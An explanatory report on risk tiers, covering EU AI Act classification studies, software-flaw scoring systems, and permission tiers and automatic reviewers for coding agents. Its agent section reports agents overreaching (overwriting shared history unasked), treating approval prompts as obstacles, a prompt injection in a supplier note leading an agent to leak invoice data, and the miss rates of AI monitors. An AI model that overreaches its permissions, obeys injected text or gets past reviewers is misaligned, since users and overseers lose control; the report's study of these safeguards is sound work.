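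The same question caused trouble with emotion recognition for patients. Nearly half of the people who used the tree thought that a system designed to help patients wouldn't seriously breach anyone's rights, so they rated it limited-risk and never considered whether it belonged in the high-risk class.

When people judge a case as a whole, they can weigh several considerations and settle on the middle class even if they disagree about some details. A decision tree doesn't allow this, because a single answer can decide the outcome. People are also more likely to disagree somewhere on a longer path, and the longest path through the Delft tree has 12 questions. If two people had a 95% chance of agreeing on each question, independent of the others, they would have only a 54% chance of giving the same 12 answers, although different answers sometimes lead to the same class.

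Participants with a legal background agreed less when they used the tree, even on the obvious cases. Hanif and colleagues suggest that these participants already shared an intuition about how to classify systems, and that the tree led them to different answers. This is plausible, but each alpha for the legal group is based on only 14 ratings, so one or two different answers could have changed it noticeably.

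A decision tree makes it easier to find the cause of a disagreement. Several participants couldn't tell when harm to fundamental rights becomes "significant", and a regulator who learned this could define the term or drop the question. Under the final Act, a provider starts with lists of banned practices and high-risk uses rather than a general question about harm, so some of the confusion came from Hanif's decision to put protected values first. The experiment is therefore better evidence against Hanif's tree than against decision trees in general.

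The other non-obvious cases divided people for different reasons:

- One system measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going for longer. Participants disagreed over whether it manipulates the driver or supports the driver at work. Among those without a legal background, the answers covered all four classes.
- Another estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Participants chose between prohibited and high-risk, partly because they disagreed over whether past offenders count as a vulnerable group.
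- A third transcribes speech. Most people chose between minimal-risk and limited-risk, but one rated it prohibited because he believed that all AI poses significant risks to people.

Some of this disagreement isn't error. Hanif and colleagues list two possible classes each for the social robot and the transcription system.

### How far the Delft results reach

The participants worked from one-sentence descriptions and spent about 100 seconds on each system. Some asked for details such as what data a system used or what its output was for. A provider knows its own product and can spend weeks classifying it, so real assessments may agree more than these did. They may also agree more because experts already considered half of these systems difficult, and most AI systems on the market are probably much easier to classify.

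Another weakness is that every participant used the articles first and the tree second. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues acknowledge in *Tough Decisions?*, a conference paper on the same 16 people, that participants learned as they went along. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement on the obvious cases. It is a less plausible explanation for the drop on the non-obvious ones, though tiredness might have contributed.

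The participants in the Delft experiment had no product to sell, but a company that does can exploit honest disagreement by asking several advisers and following the most convenient opinion. Suppose 30% of lawyers would sincerely conclude that a borderline recruitment tool is exempt from the high-risk class. A company that asks one lawyer has a 30% chance of hearing this. If it asks three independently, the chance that at least one says so is 66%, and with five it is 83%. The company can then show the authorities a competent opinion written in good faith. The Delft experiment suggests that companies could do this with some systems, though it doesn't show that they do.

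### What practitioners find difficult

In a larger study, *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff used a web-based decision tree for the final Act to classify systems from their own work. Eleven used it while researchers watched, and 67 used it alone. Because participants brought their own systems, the study measured how hard they found the task, but not whether two people would give the same system the same answer.

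Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether EU product-safety law requires an outside body to check the product. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of any of 20 laws, far more than most engineers have.

Reported difficulty probably understates the number of mistakes, because people can misread a question without noticing. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of "safety component", which had one definition in the AI Act and another in machinery law. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could apply it confidently and get the wrong class. The 2026 amendments narrowed the AI Act's definition, but assessors still need to know which one applies. Some of the participants the researchers watched made a different mistake when they came to the banned practices, considering how someone might misuse their system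 instead of what it was for.

People can interpret the Act fairly consistently when they have its full text and a narrower task. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems into three categories. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.69, on a scale where, as with alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. They agreed most about documentation duties and least about requirements on AI-specific risks, which took more specialist judgement. Because they sorted requirements rather than systems, the result doesn't show that they would agree about the social robot.

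### Five language models and two reviewers

Language models can classify far more systems than a panel of lawyers. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe study that put about a quarter of German AI startups in the high-risk class, used five models to classify each startup's products by majority vote. Two human reviewers then checked the results. The table compares the models' ratings with the final labels for the 559 startups the institute could classify.

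| Final label | Models rated high-risk | Models rated transparency duties | Models rated low-risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk (142) | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties (147) | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk (270) | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models matched the final label for 501 startups (89.6%). They rated 57 of the other 58 too high, and most of these were low-risk startups rated high-risk. They didn't rate any high-risk startup too low.

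On their own, the models would have classed 197 startups as high-risk instead of 142, even though the institute resolved tied votes in favour of the lower class. One reason may be that the institute gave each startup the class of its riskiest product or use, and startups had about four of these on average. If the models wrongly rated 5% of harmless uses as high-risk, a startup with four harmless uses would have a 19% chance of having at least one rated high-risk. The models actually rated 18% of low-risk startups as high-risk.

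The figures in the table give an alpha of 0.84, far higher than any in the Delft experiment, but the two aren't comparable because the reviewers saw the models' label before deciding on their own. If both reviewers accepted that label, they recorded it as final, and people tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen. If the models missed a high-risk product and the reviewers accepted the mistake, the product appears in the table as a match, which may partly explain the perfect record on high-risk startups.

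The institute also left out the cases most likely to cause disagreement. It couldn't classify 69 startups, often because the answer depended on who would use a product and where. If the models and the reviewers had disagreed about all of them, agreement would fall to 80%. The institute didn't consider the Article 6(3) exemptions for procedural and preparatory tasks either, which give providers the most room to argue.

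The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date, and newer ones would probably make fewer simple mistakes. A model that always reads "preparatory" the same way would also be more consistent than a group of lawyers. But its reading could still be wrong, and a provider that knew which model a regulator used could reword its product description until it got the class it wanted.

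### Software flaws, a field with more practice

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives some reason to doubt that disagreement about the AI Act will fade as people gain experience and courts settle disputes. Security teams have used CVSS since 2005 to rate software flaws. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical".

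In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each (*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 2023). The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, but their answers still differed widely on three questions that other experts had identified as troublesome.

Participants agreed least on "Scope", which asks whether a flaw in one component can harm others outside its security boundary. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers compared answers, about 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes. One participant wrote that asking 10 people for their opinion gets you "10 coin tosses". With a 60/40 split, two people picked at random would agree only 52% of the time.

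This one answer can change the level. For example, a flaw might give an attacker full control and be easy to exploit over the internet without an account, but require a user to click on something. The formula gives it 8.8 if the scope is unchanged and 9.6 if it has changed, so the first assessor rates the flaw high and the second rates it critical. The next version of CVSS, released in late 2023, no longer includes the question.

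Participants also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them each rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% chose a different severity level for at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 up and 24 down. This nearly even split looks more like noise than the result of people learning something that made them stricter or more lenient, which would have moved most of the changed ratings in the same direction.

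Years of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy on the three questions. Participants who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, as did those who knew what it said about difficult cases, but about 30% of all participants had never read it. The guidance on some of these cases was also spread over several documents. These findings are more hopeful for the AI Act than the overall level of disagreement, because the Commission's draft guidelines contain many worked examples, though these can only help people who read them.

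Some participants chose the severity level first, then picked answers to match. One thought a minor weakness deserved a low rating, so they arbitrarily answered that an attacker would need physical access to the machine. This participant gained nothing by it and may well have been right about the severity. But a vendor could do the same to make its flaw look less serious, and the record would show only a questionable answer to one of eight questions.

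Wunder and colleagues chose common flaws that cause arguments, so their results don't measure how often assessors disagree about an average flaw. But the results show that long practice, detailed rules and a precise formula aren't enough to make assessors agree when they understand one of the inputs differently.

### Agreement on capability levels

The wording of AI companies' capability levels is similarly open to interpretation. For example, assessors could disagree about how many hardened systems count as "many" at OpenAI's Critical level. Companies' published ratings don't show how often experts would disagree about the same system, because each company rates its own models by its own definitions.

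Unanimity inside a company is also weak evidence that different assessors would agree. All 16 Anthropic employees in the survey about Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer, but alpha can't be calculated when every answer is the same, because expected disagreement is zero. Colleagues may also agree because they share the same information and employer. The AI Security Institute's support for Astra's Critical rating is closer to a second opinion, but the institute, like the reviewers of the German startups, knew the first answer before giving its own.

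To measure agreement properly, several teams would have to rate the same test results, each choosing a tier before seeing the others' choices. The choice of models would matter as much as the number of teams. If two teams rated 20 models that were all two standard deviations from a threshold, they would probably disagree about only one, and the scheme would look reliable. The sample would also need borderline models, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic placed in a higher tier because they couldn't rule out that the models belonged there.

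## What happens at the edges of permission tiers for AI agents?

A coding agent can reach the edge of a permission tier hundreds of times a day, whereas AI companies assess a new model a few times a year. Usually a developer in the middle of other work has to decide on the spot whether the agent may go ahead. Most of the evidence is therefore about habit rather than deliberate gaming.

### How coding agents sort actions

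Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets its permission tiers with allow, ask and deny rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so the strictest matching rule applies. If a developer denies every command for a cloud service, a narrower rule that allows one of those commands has no effect.

When no rule covers an action, the session's mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder skip this review. By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data outside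 the organisation.

OpenAI's Codex relies more on where an action takes place. *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex starts in a sandbox, a closed-off area with no network access, where it can typically change only the current project. It works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. OpenAI also offers a stricter policy, under which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and another under which it never asks.

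### Tools, commands and consequences

A rule about a whole tool is the easiest to write. If a developer denies the shell, the agent can't run any shell commands. This is crude, because the agent uses the same shell to list files and to delete them. A rule about a single command is more precise, and can let the agent run a project's tests and nothing else.

The same command can be harmless or destructive, depending on the circumstances. "git reset --hard" returns a project's files to the last saved version, which does no damage if the developer has saved everything but can destroy a day's work if they haven't. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one leaks it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks ordinary, but whoever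 approves it approves everything in the script. In 31 of the reports, the approval prompt showed the user a command without making its effect clear.

Sorting by consequence avoids this problem, but it requires predicting the consequence. Claude Code's auto mode checks for unsaved work before a reset, and whether a repository is public before a push. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a more general approach, in which a language model labels each tool by what it can do, such as spend, send or delete. Three people who labelled 120 tools by type of action agreed well, with an alpha of 0.88. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model's action labels matched theirs completely for 69%. In a simulation of rules forbidding one type of action, the model let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked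 and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so these error rates are probably higher than for typical tools.

### A score for whole agents

Organisations can also sort whole agents into tiers. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a scheme for financial institutions that gives each agent a score:

score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

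Impact measures the harm the agent could do, from 1 to 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score adds 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data, 1 for each that reads external data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes and 5 for each that makes irreversible ones, and is capped at 20. An agent is in Tier 1 if it scores 28.5 or more, Tier 2 if it scores at least 15.2 but less than 28.5, and Tier 3 if it scores lower. Before deployment, the institution must collect at least 500 samples of a Tier 1 agent's reasoning, 200 for Tier 2 and 50 for Tier 3.

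An agent with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 5 has 27 points before tools are counted. If it has one tool that makes reversible changes and three that read internal data, its tool score is 4 and its total is 28.6, which puts it in Tier 1. Removing one of the read-only tools lowers the total to 28.4 and moves the agent to Tier 2. This reduces the score by less than 1% but the required number of samples by 60%, even though the agent can still do almost as much damage. Small notches like this one make firms stop just short of a threshold.

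Narayanan and Nagaraj designed the score so that a long list of harmless tools wouldn't inflate it, and they state that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. Their proof shows only that tools contribute at most 8 points, too few to reach Tier 2 by themselves. An agent that already has 27 points can still move up a tier because of one read-only tool. In their invented inventory of 17 agents, two would each drop a tier if they lost one tool that makes reversible changes.

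Disagreement about autonomy has a much larger effect. If one assessor rates the example agent's autonomy a 5 and another rates it a 4, the resulting scores are 28.6 and 23.2.

### How people answer approval prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of the company's own traffic.

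An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces human approval. But low stakes don't easily explain why the refusal rate fell as the session went on.

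Many users turn off approval prompts. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of all interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the agent work.

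*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, found similar habits. When asked how they supervise coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said this. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to check requests less.

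Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't random and the developers described their own behaviour, so the survey can't show that knowledge makes people careless. It does suggest that warnings alone won't get developers to review more closely.

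*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable change in how people review code that agents submit to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they put less effort into comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewers' queues were also getting longer, and Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is a better explanation than learned trust in good agents.

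A habit of approving requests can also become a permanent rule. When a user approves a shell command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval for future sessions on the same project. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only show that the user is tired.

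### How wide should the middle tier be?

People stop reading approval requests when there are too many, but requiring approval for too few actions lets dangerous ones run without anyone seeing them. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, four of them dangerous and spread evenly through it. Suppose also, roughly following Anthropic's result, that the user stops 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that.

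| Actions that need approval | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions stopped, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 200 | 4 | 0.32 |
| The 20 that look riskiest | 3 | 0.51 |
| The 5 that look riskiest | 1 | 0.17 |

Asking the user to approve 20 actions stops more dangerous ones than asking about all 200, even though one dangerous action then runs without a prompt. Five would be too few. The best number depends on how well the rules identify risky actions, because a short list helps only if it includes most of them.

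Too many prompts can also lead users to remove the middle tier themselves. In the study of damaged files, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Trębacz and colleagues found that the same pressure led some OpenAI staff to write rules that allowed far more than they needed. In *Auto-review*, OpenAI advises users to "fix the boundary first" if too many mundane actions need review, for example by letting the agent write to one more folder.

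When people set the tiers themselves, they tend to put most kinds of action in the middle one. In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later.

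The group with rules saw fewer prompts, 11 on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed each action individually. When the assistant asked them about an overreaching action, they said yes 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Fatigue can't explain this, since they had fewer prompts to answer. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment didn't test this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Some of the overreach was trivial, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, but when the assistant asked 23 people about reading private messages, 17 agreed.

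### When permitted steps add up

Permission tiers usually apply to one action at a time, but harm can come from several actions together. Suppose an assistant may spend up to $50 per purchase without asking. If it makes 20 purchases of $40 each, it spends $800 without approval, although a single $800 purchase would have needed approval.

Small risks also add up across unrelated actions. If an agent takes 1,000 permitted actions, each with a 0.1% chance of causing serious damage, the chance of at least one serious accident is 63%, even though it may seem reasonable to put each action in the lowest tier.

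In other cases, the order and connection of the steps matter more than their number. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoice data into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, so the request looks fine. Only someone who knows where the report's contents came from can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

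Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed them different amounts of information.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
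| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Spelling out the combined effect seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per group, its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. People took at least twice as long to answer the two most informative prompts as the short description, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

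The same researchers built a program that tracks where each file's contents come from. It caught 95% of violations that were visible in a single action and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. Without its record of earlier steps, it caught only 20% of the violations that depended on them. A separate reviewer that judges each action without any history would have much the same weakness, however good its judgement.

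### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer the option of replacing most human approvals with review by a second model. According to Trębacz and colleagues, agents don't always respect limits, because training a model to finish its task pushes it to treat approval requests as obstacles. The reviewing model has the separate job of deciding whether an action should run.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a first version in which a reviewer read the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasons for them, so that the agent couldn't persuade it to approve an action. A quick check flagged suspicious actions, but it also flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but it also cleared some dangerous ones, which raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

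Because dangerous actions are rare, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can still produce more false alarms than correct blocks. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the reviewer stops about eight of them and blocks about 40 harmless ones. The agent can usually find another way to do the work, so each false alarm disrupts the work less than it would if the user had to step in.

Published miss rates vary widely. The two companies ran or commissioned all the tests below except one, a stress test of Claude Code's first reviewer that used deliberately ambiguous cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes that test.

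| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code, first version: 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% |
| Claude Code, first version: 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, first version: 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |
| Claude Code, later version: the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, later version: artificial attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |
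| Codex: artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Codex: artificial attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% |

As with human assessors, much of this range depends on how close the cases are to the line. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from real mistakes, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might decide to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user didn't ask for. Whether the action is allowed depends on what the user meant, and more information about the command can't settle that.

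An automatic reviewer's effect on safety depends on what it replaces. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 143. The testers caught only six that the reviewer missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89% to just under 90%. But Anthropic concedes that the reviewer's first version was arguably less safe than a developer who reads every request carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers use.

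The result also depends on what happens after the reviewer rejects an action. In a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and didn't go to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about three. Claude Code also blocks the action first, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

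A third group in Yan's experiment had a reviewer that could approve an action or refer it to the participant, but couldn't block it. The reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions, so it made no dangerous mistakes, but the participants then approved 46% of them.

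## Have continuous scores or several separate ratings worked better than tiers?

Risk tiers have two main alternatives. A continuous score places each case on a scale without categories, such as a probability of harm. A multidimensional scheme rates several aspects of a risk separately and doesn't reduce them to one level. To be worth adopting, an alternative should do better than tiers on at least some of these tests:

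- **Prediction:** the rating indicates which cases will cause harm.
- **Agreement:** different assessors give the same case the same rating.
- **Resistance to gaming:** people can't easily change the rating without changing the risk.
- **Usefulness:** the rating helps someone decide what to do.

Software security provides the closest thing to a test, because security teams rate the same flaws using tiers, a continuous score and several separate ratings, and later learn which flaws attackers exploited. AI governance has early versions of both alternatives to tiers, but hardly any severe harms have occurred to check them against.

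### A daily probability for every software flaw

Attackers exploit only about 5% of known software flaws, according to a study cited in NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025). Organisations can't patch every flaw, so a common rule is to patch all those rated high or critical by CVSS, the scoring system on which assessors often disagree. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is. Many organisations also use it to judge the risk of exploitation, although its documentation states that it doesn't measure that risk.

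The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimate daily from data such as published attack code, online discussion, the age of the flaw and its CVSS ratings. FIRST, an international association of security teams, runs the system, and the company Empirical Security develops the model.

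The table compares the two, with figures for 2025 from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* and figures for 2026 from its *Performance*. A flaw counts as exploited if attackers used it within 30 days of the scoring.

| Rule | Evaluation | Share of all flaws to patch | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of patched flaws that attackers exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS 7 or higher | 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
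| EPSS version 4, similar coverage | 2025 | 6% | About 75% | 47% |
| CVSS 7 or higher | January–May 2026 | 50.5% | 76.8% | 5.1% |
| CVSS 9 or higher | January–May 2026 | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |

About 239,000 flaws had CVSS scores in 2025. The CVSS rule would have required patching about 121,000 of them, and EPSS about 14,000. Someone who patched half of all flaws at random would cover half of the exploited ones, so the CVSS rule was only about 1.5 times as good as chance. EPSS was more than 12 times as good as chance. The critical band of CVSS did better than the two upper bands together, at 2.8 times chance, but it missed most of the exploited flaws.

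Empirical Security released version 5 of EPSS in June 2026. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data. The score measures how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, with guessing at about 0.025 and a perfect ranking at 1. The company is evaluating its own model, using exploitation data it collects itself.

An independent test found much weaker results for EPSS. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) checked the monthly EPSS scores of 1,226 flaws from before the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed them as exploited. Only 19.9% had ever scored 0.5 or more before listing, and 22.4% had no score. The data end in December 2024, before EPSS version 4.

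The two results conflict less than they seem to. Koscinski and colleagues counted a flaw as missed if its score stayed below 0.5, but a team using EPSS would set a far lower cut-off. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which introduced version 3, a cut-off of 0.088 covered 82% of exploited flaws. A flaw with a score of 0.1 would have been near the top of the patching list, even though it counted as a miss in the independent test.

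The tests also measure different things. Attackers use around 12,000 flaws a month, many of them well-known targets, and a model can do well in the developer's evaluation partly by recognising these. Koscinski and colleagues tested whether EPSS gave a warning before the exploitation was officially known. There is therefore strong evidence that EPSS helps teams sort a backlog, but much weaker evidence that it warns them of new attacks.

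CVSS seemed to do better in another part of the same study. Of 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024, 13 were known to be exploited, and CVSS gave 12 of these a score of at least 7. EPSS gave nine of them less than 0.1 and had no score for three others. But CVSS also placed more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bands, so a high score did little to distinguish the exploited flaws from the rest.

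### What the probability leaves out

EPSS doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do. Suppose a flaw in an electrical substation has a 2% chance of exploitation and an attack would cost $5 million, while a flaw in an office printer has a 60% chance and an attack would cost $20,000. The expected losses are $100,000 and $12,000, but a team that sorted by EPSS would fix the printer first.

Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, which compares four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. Devices in substations tend to have very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from attacking them. To get more informative figures, the researchers converted the 30-day probabilities into yearly ones, assuming the monthly risk stays constant. A 1% chance in 30 days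 then becomes about 11.5% in a year. The four systems still disagreed widely about which flaws mattered most.

Everyone who looks up a flaw in EPSS on the same day gets the same number, which avoids the disputes over wording that arise with CVSS. But users depend on a model they can't inspect. One member of the EPSS interest group objected that the group has no formal oversight of how the model works. That member was from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helped develop a rival scheme.

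There is a little evidence on whether continuous scores can be gamed. Ikar (2024), in *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, picked an obscure flaw, posted computer-written messages about it on social media, and created a public code repository that was named as an exploit but contained only an empty file. The flaw's score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, moving it from the 41st percentile to the 51st. These scores must be percentages, since most flaws scored above 0.1. Even after the manipulation, the score would have had to be about 60 times as high to reach the version 3 cut-off of 0.088 (8.8%).

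This was a single flaw, and Ikar works for a security company that sells its own risk ranking. The result suggests that someone can change an EPSS score with little effort, but not that they can change it by much. A CVSS rating can be easier to change, because one disputed answer can raise a flaw from high to critical.

### A decision tree over separate factors

Carnegie Mellon researchers introduced Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019 as an alternative to a single severity score. An assessor answers a few separate questions about a flaw, and a decision tree turns the answers into a recommended action. CISA made its own version for the US government, with four questions:

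- Have attackers exploited the flaw, is there only a public demonstration of how to do it, or neither?
- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the affected software?
- Can attackers automate the early stages of an attack?
- Is the possible effect on the organisation's mission and on public well-being low, medium or high?

These answers can combine in 36 ways (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), and the tree assigns each combination to one of four actions. "Track" means patching on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means patching sooner than usual, and "Act" means patching as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

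SSVC therefore still has tiers, but each one is an instruction, so the categories match the responses well. It also keeps the separate answers on record, so two teams that choose different actions can see whether they disagree about the attackers or about their own organisation. Because the tree lists every combination of answers, its designers can check each outcome directly instead of doing arithmetic on ranked levels, which can put risks in the wrong order.

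The first test of assessor agreement, reported in CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, had mixed results. Six analysts used the same fact sheets to rate nine flaws twice, once from the point of view of the software's supplier and once from that of an organisation using it. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the analysts rated | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- |
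| State of exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Exposure of the system | 0.48 |
| Value of the supplier's products | 0.26 |
| Impact on the mission | 0.15 |
| Impact on safety | 0.12 |
| Final priority for users | 0.30 |
| Final priority for suppliers | 0.23 |

Analysts agreed well on what attackers were already doing, which they could read from the fact sheet, but poorly on how an attack would affect an organisation or public safety. Much of that disagreement carried over into the final priorities.

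These figures could overstate or understate the true level of agreement. Five of the six analysts had designed the scheme, and all six discussed their differences before anyone calculated the figures, which should have raised agreement. But this kind of kappa treats even a small difference between ratings as complete disagreement, and analysts rarely chose opposite ends of a scale. CERT/CC made about ten changes afterwards, including removing the question about the supplier's products, but didn't repeat the test on the new version.

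Language models haven't solved the problem either. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested several models on the SSVC questions. Only DeepSeek's model reached even "fair" agreement with the reference decisions, on a measure that gives credit for near misses. All the models tended to rate risks too high. They are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

The questions people agree on least can have a large effect on the outcome. Koscinski and colleagues didn't know how important the affected systems were to any particular organisation, so they applied CISA's tree three times, with the last answer set to low, medium and high. All 13 exploited Microsoft flaws got the most urgent rating when it was high, but five of them got the least urgent rating when it was low. The designers partly intended this, since a flaw in a hospital's equipment is more urgent than the same flaw in a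 test laboratory. But it also means a manager can reduce the number of urgent patches by describing the organisation's systems as less important.

SSVC and EPSS can't be compared straightforwardly on how well they predict exploitation, because one of SSVC's inputs is whether exploitation has already happened. Koscinski and colleagues found that the top 100 flaws under CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system had only five in common. They advise against averaging the scores, because each system assesses something different, but Hellsten and colleagues favour a combined score.

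Both positions can be right, depending on how someone combines the numbers. Multiplying a probability of attack by an estimated loss gives an expected loss, as in the substation example. Averaging an EPSS probability with a CVSS severity score gives a number with no clear meaning. It also counts some facts twice, because EPSS already uses CVSS data.

### The US terror alert

Outside computing, the United States has also replaced a tier scheme with more specific information. From 2002, the federal government rated the threat of terrorism on a five-colour scale of green, blue, yellow, orange and red. The national level was yellow most of the time and never dropped to green or blue, so in practice the scale had three levels.

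A likely reason some levels went unused is that an official who lowered the level shortly before an attack would have faced far more blame than one who left it too high for years. AI companies face similar pressure to keep a precautionary rating once they have adopted it. The colours were also of little use to the public, because people couldn't tell from a change from yellow to orange what to look for or how to act.

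In 2011 the government replaced the colour scale with notices about particular threats. Each notice describes what officials can disclose about the threat, suggests what people can do, and expires on a set date unless officials renew it. Officials therefore have to justify keeping a warning in place, whereas under the scale they had to justify lowering one. The notices are more useful than a colour, but it is hard to measure whether they predict attacks better, because attacks are rare and a warning may itself prevent one.

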